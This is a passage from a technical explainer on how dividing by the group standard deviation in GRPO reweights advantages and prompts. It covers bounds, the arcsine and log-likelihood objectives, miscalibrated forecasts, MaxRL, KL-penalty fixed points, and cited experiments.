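$$\sigma^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\Big(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\Big) = \frac{d^2}{G-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{|d|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

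Statisticians know this as Samuelson's inequality. A response reaches the limit exactly when all the others have the same reward.

The top response in group A has a z-score of 1.72, close to the limit of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$. If the reward model had scored it 40.4 instead of 4.4, its mean-centred advantage would have risen from 2.4 to 29.4, but its z-score would have risen by less than 0.01. The other three z-scores would have moved to −0.59, −0.58 and −0.57. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore limits the advantage that one extreme reward can get, but such a reward can still make the other responses' advantages nearly equal.

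With two responses, the advantages always reach their maximum magnitude, which is 1. The deviations are $\pm\tfrac12(r_1 - r_2)$ and the standard deviation is $\tfrac12|r_1 - r_2|$, so the better response gets $+1$ and the worse one $-1$. Rewards of 1.0 and 1.2 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 1.0 and 4.4, although under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred is 55% for the first pair and 97% for the second. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that GRPO with two responses optimizes a pairwise preference by raising the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the old.

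In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation discards any information in the size of the difference between the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses rewards that multiply a response's quality by a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. Two responses in a pair get the same bonus, so it cannot affect which of them scores higher. It can still make the advantages larger in magnitude for more diverse pairs, but the division removes this effect. If the two qualities tie, both advantages are zero with or without the division.

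With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation loses no information in groups of two, because every mixed pair has a standard deviation of 1/2 and the division doubles all advantages. Mixed groups of three also all have the same standard deviation, $\sqrt 2/3$. The division scales some mixed groups differently from others only when groups have four or more responses.

### Which groups get the largest updates?

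An advantage of 2.65 looks like a big push, but only one response in the group gets it. To find the effect of the whole group, write $\bar s_+$ for the average of the gradients $s_i$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. Then

$$\frac1G \sum_i \hat A_i s_i = \frac1G\left(k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar s_-\right) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

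Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The mean-centred advantages are $\sigma$ times the z-scores, so without the division the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The identity holds for any vectors $s_i$, so it also covers GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response.

Both versions therefore move the model from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, and differ only in the coefficient. For groups of eight, relative to an even split, the coefficients are:

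| Correct responses | With the division ($\sigma$) | Without it ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the lead that evenly split groups have over lopsided ones, but doesn't reverse it. In a group of eight responses, the absolute advantages after division total 5.3 when one response is correct and 8 when four are. Descriptions of the division often obscure this. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), for example, describes it as giving more weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, relative to the middle. That is correct as a comparison with the undivided update, but it is easy to misread as a claim that lopsided groups dominate training.

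These ratios compare only coefficients, but the vector $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ also varies from group to group. For a given prompt, its average does not depend on how many responses are correct. Given $k$, the correct responses are still independent draws from the policy's distribution over correct responses, and likewise for the wrong ones. The average update from groups with one correct response is therefore 0.66 times the average update from evenly split groups on the same prompt. Comparing different prompts also requires knowing how often each split occurs and how the average of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ changes with the success rate.

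Bay and Yearick go further and call $\sigma$ the length of the update. That holds for the policy in their simulations, which has a single parameter per prompt and for which $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always equals 1, but not for a language model. When only one response is correct, $\bar s_+$ is the gradient of a single response, with no averaging to cancel its noise, so the difference vector tends to be longer. The squares of the z-scores in a mixed group always sum to $G$. If the response gradients were all equally long and at right angles to each other, every mixed group would therefore produce an update of the same length, however its responses split. A lopsided group's update would contain less signal and more noise. Gradient norms logged during training might differ little between lopsided and evenly split groups, even though the evenly split ones contribute more to the average direction.

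### When the average update changes direction

The standard deviation depends on the sampled responses, including the one whose advantage it scales, so the proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged does not cover dividing by the standard deviation.

Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage that response $y$ gets over all the groups it could appear in. The expected update on the prompt is then $\mathbb{E}_y[a(y)\, s(y)]$, while the true gradient is $\mathbb{E}_y[r(y)\, s(y)]$. By the baseline argument, adding a constant to $a$ doesn't change the expected update, so the update is guaranteed to be a multiple of the true gradient only if $a(y)$ is a straight-line function of the reward. With two possible rewards it always is, because a straight line passes through any two points. For 0/1 rewards, the division can therefore change the length of a prompt's average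 update but not its direction. The same is true of the bias that Yang and colleagues find in mixed groups, which they prove remains after the division.

With three or more possible rewards, the points need not lie on a line. Suppose the policy earns 0, 1 or 4 on a prompt with the probabilities below. Working through all the possible groups of four gives the average z-scores:

| Reward | Probability | Reward minus expected reward | Average z-score |
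|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.1 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 30% | −0.1 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 20% | +2.9 | +1.30 |

A response with reward 1 is slightly worse than the policy's average, so the true gradient lowers its probability a little, but the z-score advantage raises it on average. In a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, this response is 0.75 above the mean and gets an advantage of +1.73. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 4, it is 0.75 below the mean but gets only −0.58, because the standard deviation is three times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives less weight to comparisons with a rare excellent response than to comparisons with the common bad ones.

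Larger groups reduce the problem because a single response hardly affects their standard deviation. With groups of 64, the average z-score for a reward of 1 in this example is slightly negative, as it should be. In an appendix to *SocialRL*, a paper on training models for social dialogue, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the general result. With independently sampled responses, the expected GRPO gradient is the true gradient divided by $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation in the limit of infinitely large groups, plus an error of order $1/G$. They add that the learning rate can absorb the factor $1/\sigma_0$. That works for a single prompt but not for a whole dataset, because $\sigma_0$ differs between prompts. The error is also larger when rewards are skewed, as they are in the example.

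Averages like these predict where training ends up, at least in small cases. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick one of four options. Each option had a fixed quality, and responses earned a bonus for differing from the rest of their group. No formula exists for the policy at which GRPO with the division should settle, so they calculated it numerically. With groups of four and of eight, the trained model's probability for each option ended within 0.01 of the calculated value.

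### Overconfident predictions

In one kind of task, even very large groups do not remove the distortion. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability that an event happens. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a prediction $\hat p$ earns $\log \hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1 - \hat p)$ if it doesn't. This reward is standard for this task because a model maximizes its expected reward by predicting the true probability $p$.

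The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. The "language model" was a table of probabilities for choosing, in each category, one of 99 tokens that stood for predictions from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, the model ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below 0.5. With PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without the division, its predictions ended up close to the true probabilities.

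The second experiment trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from a study in which biologists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time in human cells. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Training used groups of four, and the test genes did not appear in the training data.

The table below shows calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one that didn't.

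| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, at 0.75 on the synthetic data and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR data. Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is above or below one half, which overconfidence doesn't change, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

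Bereket and Leskovec trace this overconfidence to how groups are scored. All the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the group's standard deviation depends on whether the event happened. When the predictions are mostly above one half, the rewards spread out more if the event did not happen, because $\log(1-\hat p)$ is steeper there than $\log \hat p$. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for confident predictions that turned out wrong.

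The effect is easiest to see when the predictions in a group lie close together. If the event happened, the rewards rise roughly in a straight line with the prediction, and if it didn't, they fall roughly in a straight line. Standardizing removes the slope of the line and leaves only its direction. The highest prediction in the group then gets some advantage $+z$ if the event happened and about $-z$ if it didn't, so on average it gets

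$$p\,z - (1-p)\,z = (2p - 1)\,z.$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, whatever the model currently predicts. If the event has a true probability of 0.7, a model that already predicts 0.9 is still pushed upwards. Without the division, the push is proportional to $p/\hat p - (1-p)/(1-\hat p)$. This equals −2.2 for the same model, which moves its prediction back down, and zero when $\hat p = p$. The division removes the slope, which contains the information about how badly a confident prediction failed.

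The argument requires only that rewards rise with the prediction for one outcome and fall with it for the other, so it isn't specific to the logarithm. This supports Bereket and Leskovec's suspicion that the problem affects other scoring rules of this type. They calculated the average advantages for one such rule, the Brier score (minus the squared error), and found the same bias.

They also calculated average advantages with groups of 1,000, so small group size does not explain the bias. This does not contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, which requires independent rewards. If each response faced its own independent outcome, the two standard deviations would converge as the group grew, and the bias would fade. But the data usually contain only one outcome per question.

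On the synthetic data, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 with one gradient step per batch and with ten, and with both a loose clip and a very tight one. Its CRISPR figure of 0.292 is harder to interpret because the GRPO checkpoint was chosen differently. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best reward on validation data. For GRPO, they used the same training step as for the others, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training, because they wanted to see where GRPO converges. Stopping earlier would presumably have given a better GRPO model.

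None of this applies directly to mathematics problems with a known answer and 0/1 rewards, where each prompt's average update points in the correct direction.

### Which standard deviation, and how much to add to it

The formulas so far use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. The sample standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead. NumPy computes the first by default and PyTorch the second, so two programs that implement the published GRPO formula can produce different advantages. Using the sample version multiplies every z-score by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is 0.71 for two responses, 0.87 for four, 0.94 for eight and 0.99 for sixty-four. For example, the only correct response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47 instead of 2.65.

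Like the leave-one-out factor, this matters only if group sizes vary or the loss contains a KL penalty.

Most programs also add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation, so that a group with identical rewards gives zero divided by $\varepsilon$ instead of zero divided by zero. The default is $10^{-6}$ in ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module*, part of an open-source training library. For 0/1 rewards, this is negligible in mixed groups, where the standard deviation is at least 0.33 with eight responses and 0.12 with sixty-four.

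The choice of $\varepsilon$ can matter a lot for learned rewards. If we shrink all the gaps in group A by a factor of 1,000, the rewards become 1.0000, 1.0002, 1.0004 and 1.0034. A human judge could not tell these responses apart, and the differences may be only noise in the reward model. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the z-scores are still −0.72, −0.57, −0.43 and 1.72, to two decimals. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting gradient noise, and this bound grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the top response would get only 0.02, compared with 1.61 in the original group A.

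A larger $\varepsilon$ is a compromise between dividing and not dividing. For 0/1 rewards, the coefficient in the identity becomes $\sigma^2/(\sigma + \varepsilon)$, which is close to $\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is small and nearly proportional to $\sigma^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is large. With groups of eight, the update from a group with one correct response is 0.66 times the update from a group with four when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, 0.61 times when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 0.49 times when $\varepsilon = 1$.

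The constant $\varepsilon$ also appears in a bound from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) on how much replacing one response can change a prompt's gradient. The bound contains the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is $10^{12}$ at the usual setting of $10^{-6}$, so it guarantees almost nothing.

ModelScope's module also has an optional threshold and skips any group whose standard deviation is at or below it. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, any threshold from 0 to 0.33 removes only groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, while a threshold of 0.35 also removes groups with exactly one correct or one wrong response. With learned rewards, the right threshold depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

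Hugging Face's TRL, another widely used library, also lets users turn the division off. The *TRL documentation* warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards. With a reward model whose scores are ten times larger, every advantage would be ten times larger. Adam would undo most of the effect on update size, but a KL penalty in the loss would become ten times weaker relative to the reward term.

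## How the division reweights easy and hard prompts

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, so training no longer maximizes the average success rate. With large groups, it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt. This function is steepest where the model almost never or almost always succeeds.

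### The arcsine objective

A mixed group's update is $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards and the two vectors are the average gradients of the correct and the wrong responses. The average gradient of a correct response is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p}{p},$$

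and by the same steps that of a wrong response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference between them is $\nabla p / (p(1-p))$, however many responses happen to be correct. The expected update on the prompt is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is the prompt's difficulty weight. Without the division, the weight is $(G-1)/G$ for every prompt. With the division, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows, and the weight approaches

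$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng. Statisticians have used the same function, the arcsine transform, to analyse proportions since the 1930s. The observed success rate in $G$ trials has variance $p(1-p)/G$, but after the transform the variance is about $1/G$ for almost any $p$.

A prompt with a large weight can still produce a small update, because $\nabla p$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the policy had one parameter per prompt, the log-odds of success, $\nabla p$ would equal $p(1-p)$. A prompt with $p = 0.01$ has five times the weight of one with $p = 0.5$, but its expected update would be a fifth as large. Without the division, it would be a twenty-fifth as large.

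Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using the solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems, treating each problem as having its own parameter. In the large-group limit, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. The change was much smaller in a simulated training run with groups of eight, where the share from the extreme problems was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

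In the same simulation, the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 in 150 steps with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from step size rather than weighting, since $\sigma$ is at most 1/2 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

### An objective for every advantage

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that many ways of setting advantages from 0/1 rewards amount to maximizing the average of some function $h(p)$. The arcsine is one such function. The result covers any advantage that depends only on whether the response is correct and on how many of the other $G-1$ responses are correct.

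Suppose $s$ of the others are correct. Let $b_s$ be the advantage this response gets if it is correct and $a_s$ the advantage it gets if it is wrong. The other responses are independent of this one, so the average of its advantage times its gradient is

$$b_s \nabla p + a_s \nabla(1-p) = (b_s - a_s)\,\nabla p.$$

Averaging over $s$, which has a binomial distribution, gives the difficulty weight

$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{G-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

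If $b_s$ is always larger than $a_s$, then $h$ increases with $p$. On average, only the difference $b_s - a_s$ matters. Plain REINFORCE uses $b_s = 1$ and $a_s = 0$, and the leave-one-out advantage uses $b_s = 1 - s/(G-1)$ and $a_s = -s/(G-1)$. The difference is 1 in both cases, so both methods maximize $p$ and differ only in noise.

A third method trains only on the correct responses and averages their gradients. Here $a_s = 0$ and $b_s = G/(s+1)$, and the sum simplifies to $(1 - (1-p)^G)/p$. For large groups this is close to $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. For the z-score advantage, the difference is

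$$b_s - a_s = \sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}.$$

In the large-group limit, the weights of the three objectives are:

| Success rate $p$ | $h = p$ | $h = 2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $h = \log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The arcsine gives a prompt with a 90% success rate the same weight as one with a 10% success rate, while the logarithm gives it about a ninth of the weight. Davis and Recht also mention dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which gives weights near $1/(p(1-p))$ and an objective close to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

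The correspondence does not cover GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response, because this averaging makes the weight depend on the response's length as well as its correctness.

### What a finite group can represent

The derivative $h'$ is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $G-1$, and suitable choices of $a_s$ and $b_s$ can produce any such polynomial. A group of $G$ responses can therefore represent exactly those functions $h$ that are polynomials of degree at most $G$. The logarithm and the arcsine are not polynomials, so no finite group can represent them exactly. For a smooth target $h$, Davis and Recht suggest setting $b_s - a_s = h'(s/(G-1))$. The resulting function approaches the target as $G$ grows.

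Maximizing $\log p$ exactly requires the number of samples to vary. Davis and Recht's procedure keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses and then averages their gradients. The average number of samples it needs is proportional to $1/p$, so a prompt with a success rate of 1% takes an average of 100 samples per correct response.

A polynomial also cannot go to infinity at $p = 0$, as the arcsine's weight does. The largest weight that the z-score advantage can give is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which it approaches as $p$ goes to 0 or 1. For groups of 8 and 64, the exact weights are:

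| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 64$ | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With groups of eight, no prompt can have more than 1.43 times the weight of a prompt at $p = 0.5$. The limiting formula for large groups, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, would put the ratio at 5 for $p = 0.01$ and at 16 for $p = 0.001$. Much of the literature on this weighting quotes that formula, but it badly overstates the effect at common group sizes. In most groups on such prompts, every response gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing.

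Bay and Yearick give an approximate correction. A group of $G$ achieves a fraction of about

$$1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

of the limiting weight. For $p = 0.5$ and groups of eight this gives 94%, close to the exact 93%. For $p = 0.05$ it gives 67%, where the exact figure is 54%, and for $p = 0.01$ it is negative, so it is useful only away from the extremes. By exact calculation, reaching 95% of the limiting weight takes 11 responses at $p = 0.5$ and 69 at $p = 0.05$.

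That is a reason to use larger groups on hard prompts only if one wants to maximize the arcsine. Group size affects both the objective and the noise with the z-score advantage, but only the noise with the leave-one-out advantage.

### Two prompts and three policies

If one policy has a higher success rate than another on every prompt, it scores higher under every increasing $h$. The choice of $h$ matters when policies trade one prompt off against another. Suppose a model can end up as one of three policies, with these success rates on two prompts:

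| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average $p$ | Average $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Average $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 1.68 | −0.64 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.54 | **1.86** | −1.26 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.65 | **−0.62** |

Policy A has the highest average success rate, policy B the highest arcsine score and policy C the highest log score. The arcsine score gives large weight to improvements on prompts that the model has almost solved. Raising a success rate from 0.99 to 1.00 adds about as much to it as raising one from 0.50 to 0.60. The logarithm heavily penalizes a success rate of 0.08, so policy C scores highest on that measure because its success is spread evenly across prompts.

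This comparison also shows that the arcsine objective does not simply favor hard prompts. It scores policy B above policy A, even though B gives up success on one prompt to solve the other every time. B's lead is 0.18 in the large-group limit. With groups of eight, the weights are much flatter, and integrating them exactly gives a lead of about 0.004.

### Dividing by the group mean

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose an advantage that gives extra weight to hard prompts only. Their method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

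$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\bar r},$$

with no update if all the responses are wrong. In a group of eight with one correct response, the correct one gets 7 and the others get −1 each. With seven correct, each correct response gets 0.14 and the wrong one gets −1. The group's update is $(1 - k/G)(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, where $k$ is the number of correct responses, so its coefficient is just the fraction of responses that are wrong. Averaging over groups gives the difficulty weight

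$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^{G-1}}{p}.$$

For groups of eight, the weight is 6.8 at $p = 0.01$, 5.2 at $p = 0.1$, 2.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.1 at $p = 0.9$. As $p$ approaches 0, the weight approaches $G-1$, whereas the z-score's weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and the leave-one-out advantage's weight stays constant.

Tajwar and colleagues arrive at this through the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

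The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, which equals one minus pass@$k$, the probability that at least one succeeds. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore a sum of pass@$k$ gradients with weights $1/k$. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and MaxRL with $G$ responses keeps the first $G-1$, so its objective gets closer to $\log p$ as the group grows.

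They call maximum likelihood the principled objective because it is standard in supervised learning, where a classifier maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht object that $\log p$ is a maximum-likelihood objective only if there is a single correct response. The first view is right for problems with one correct final answer, since $p$ is then the model's total probability of giving that answer, by whatever reasoning, and $\log p$ is its log-likelihood. The objection is right for tasks such as programming, where many different programs can pass the tests. There is then no single label, and $\log p$ is one way among others to weight the prompts.

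Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with RLOO and GRPO. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on an effectively unlimited supply of mazes. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, they trained a model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes over the same problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10. MaxRL learned more slowly, but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

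They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one attempt and did clearly better with many. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. The theory predicts an advantage on pass@$k$, since $\log p$ is a mixture of pass@$k$ objectives. The single-attempt results, where the gains over GRPO were smaller, matter more for the claim that the weighting is better in general.

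In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) also divided by the mean when training a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. Early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation.

A possible drawback of such steep weights is that a prompt with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard prompt. When a response happens to match the wrong key, MaxRL pushes the model towards it with an advantage of up to $G-1$.

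### Where GRPO settles with a KL penalty

If a policy could set its probabilities on each prompt independently, every increasing $h$ would have the same optimum, a success rate of 1 on every prompt. A KL penalty prevents this. Vojnovic and Yun derive GRPO's stationary policies under that penalty, ignoring clipping.

GRPO's penalty does not have quite the effect its name suggests. Shao and colleagues chose an estimator that has the correct average value for the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$. But when the current policy samples the responses, the average gradient of this estimator is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$, with the two policies swapped. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ over all the groups it could appear in. Setting the total gradient to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

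$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}.$$

The usual RLHF objective, with the divergence the other way round and unscaled rewards, leads to $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ instead.

Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation for questions with two possible answers, one of which earns the higher reward. Their solution also covers any number of responses with 0/1 rewards, because GRPO multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor. Let $q$ be the reference model's success rate. In a group of two, a correct response gets an advantage of 1 if the other is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. The equation becomes $p\,(1 - (1-p)/\beta) = q$, and its solution is

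$$p = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta q}\Big).$$

In very large groups, a correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the equation is $\beta(p - q) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$p = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 q + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

In both cases $p$ is higher than $q$ unless $q$ is 0 or 1. For a reference model that succeeds 1% of the time, the success rates are:

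| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Groups of two | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.510 |

The first row uses the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath*. At that setting the starting point hardly matters, because for any nonzero $q$ the success rate is at least $1-\beta$ for groups of two and $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for large groups. If $q$ is zero, the policy never produces a correct response and $p$ stays at zero.

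The formula for groups of two also applies to very large groups without the division, because a correct response's advantage is $1-p$ in both cases. The table therefore shows the division's effect in large groups. At $\beta = 0.04$, the division lowers the final error rate from 4.0% to 0.16%. Vojnovic and Yun attribute this to a change in the effective penalty. Dividing the rewards by $\sigma$ is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, so the penalty weakens as the policy becomes more consistent.

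If judgements are noisy, the better answer does not always win. The formula for groups of two still holds, but with $\beta$ divided by the margin, the probability that the better answer wins minus the probability that it loses. With $\beta = 0.04$, a margin of 0.2 lowers the guaranteed success rate from 0.96 to 0.8.

Vojnovic and Yun also consider GRPO with the intended divergence in place of the swapped one. In the large-group limit, a small $\beta$ then gives a success rate of 1. A large $\beta$ gives two solutions instead of one, so the result can depend on where training starts.

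These results describe where training would settle, but it may never get there. With $q = 0.0001$ and groups of eight, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a correct response at the start.

### Is the weighting a defect?

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the weighting as a mistake and call it a question-level difficulty bias, because questions that are too easy or too hard get higher weights. They note that reinforcement learning usually standardizes advantages over a whole batch, which does not favour one question over another. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by response length.

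Their argument assumes that the goal is the average reward over the training questions, without a KL penalty. They drop the penalty because, in their view, a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy drifts, unlike a learned reward model. Given that goal, any weight that varies with $p$ is a bias by definition. But developers rarely want that average for its own sake. They choose the training questions, often filter them by difficulty, and care about performance on other questions. Including a question twice also doubles its weight, yet this is not usually called a bias. The objection to the weighting is stronger if the training questions are a fair sample of those the model will face.

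Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over $p$ itself, but they don't consider the choice very important. They compare it to choosing between two standard classification loss functions, which usually lead to similar classifiers given enough data.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the division speeds up learning. Where the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move, curvature is high, and gradient ascent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting. The paper studies a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from the normalizing term, with one correct response per prompt and exact gradients. For this policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ measures the size of the model's features. Gradient ascent can therefore take larger steps on prompts whose rewards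 vary little.

This bound alone would support dividing by the variance $p(1-p)$, but a step that large could move the policy to where the curvature is much higher. Ge and colleagues show that within a distance of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/X$, the curvature stays below $2.5X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's step, which is proportional to one over the standard deviation, is therefore safe.

They then compare upper bounds on how slowly training can converge. GRPO's bound is plain REINFORCE's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the reward standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee if that average is below 0.4. If all prompts had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80%. In the GSM8K runs, the average stayed below 0.4 throughout training.

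A better bound does not prove faster learning, because the true speeds may be far from both bounds. These bounds also concern how small a prompt's gradient becomes, and this gradient is small both when the model has solved the prompt and when it almost never succeeds.

The proof also assumes that gradients for different prompts are orthogonal, so that training on one prompt does not affect any other. Difficulty weights can then change only how quickly performance on each prompt improves. The assumption rules out the trade-offs between prompts that Liu and colleagues complain about. Ge and colleagues measured the gradients of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that they were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

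Their second method, IS-GRPO, avoids the conflict by selecting each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation and then dividing by the standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel, so the expected update points along the gradient of the average success rate. This keeps both the goal that Liu and colleagues want and the step sizes that the curvature argument recommends, and its guarantee does not require orthogonality.

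### Tests of the curvature argument

Ge and colleagues first checked whether curvature and reward variance are correlated in a real model. They estimated the Fisher information, a common stand-in for curvature, from squared gradients. Across prompts at the same point in training, its correlation with reward variance was 0.41. When they measured the two at different points in training, the correlation vanished. These results fit the theory, although the Fisher information is not the quantity the theory bounds.

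They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, separately on easier and harder problems, with groups of eight and three runs per method. The final accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs, were:

| Test | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easier problems | 97.2% ± 0.4 | 95.1% ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K, harder problems | 87.1% ± 1.2 | 84.2% ± 1.5 |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% ± 0.9 | 54.1% ± 1.3 |

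The two methods had nearly identical results for the first 100 steps. On the harder problems, the gap between them then widened to about 7 points by step 300 and narrowed to about 3 by step 500. With three runs each, the final gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Tuning does not explain the gap, because both methods used the learning rate that worked best without the division. The condition for a better guarantee already held during the first 100 steps, when the results were nearly identical, so it does not predict when the division helps.

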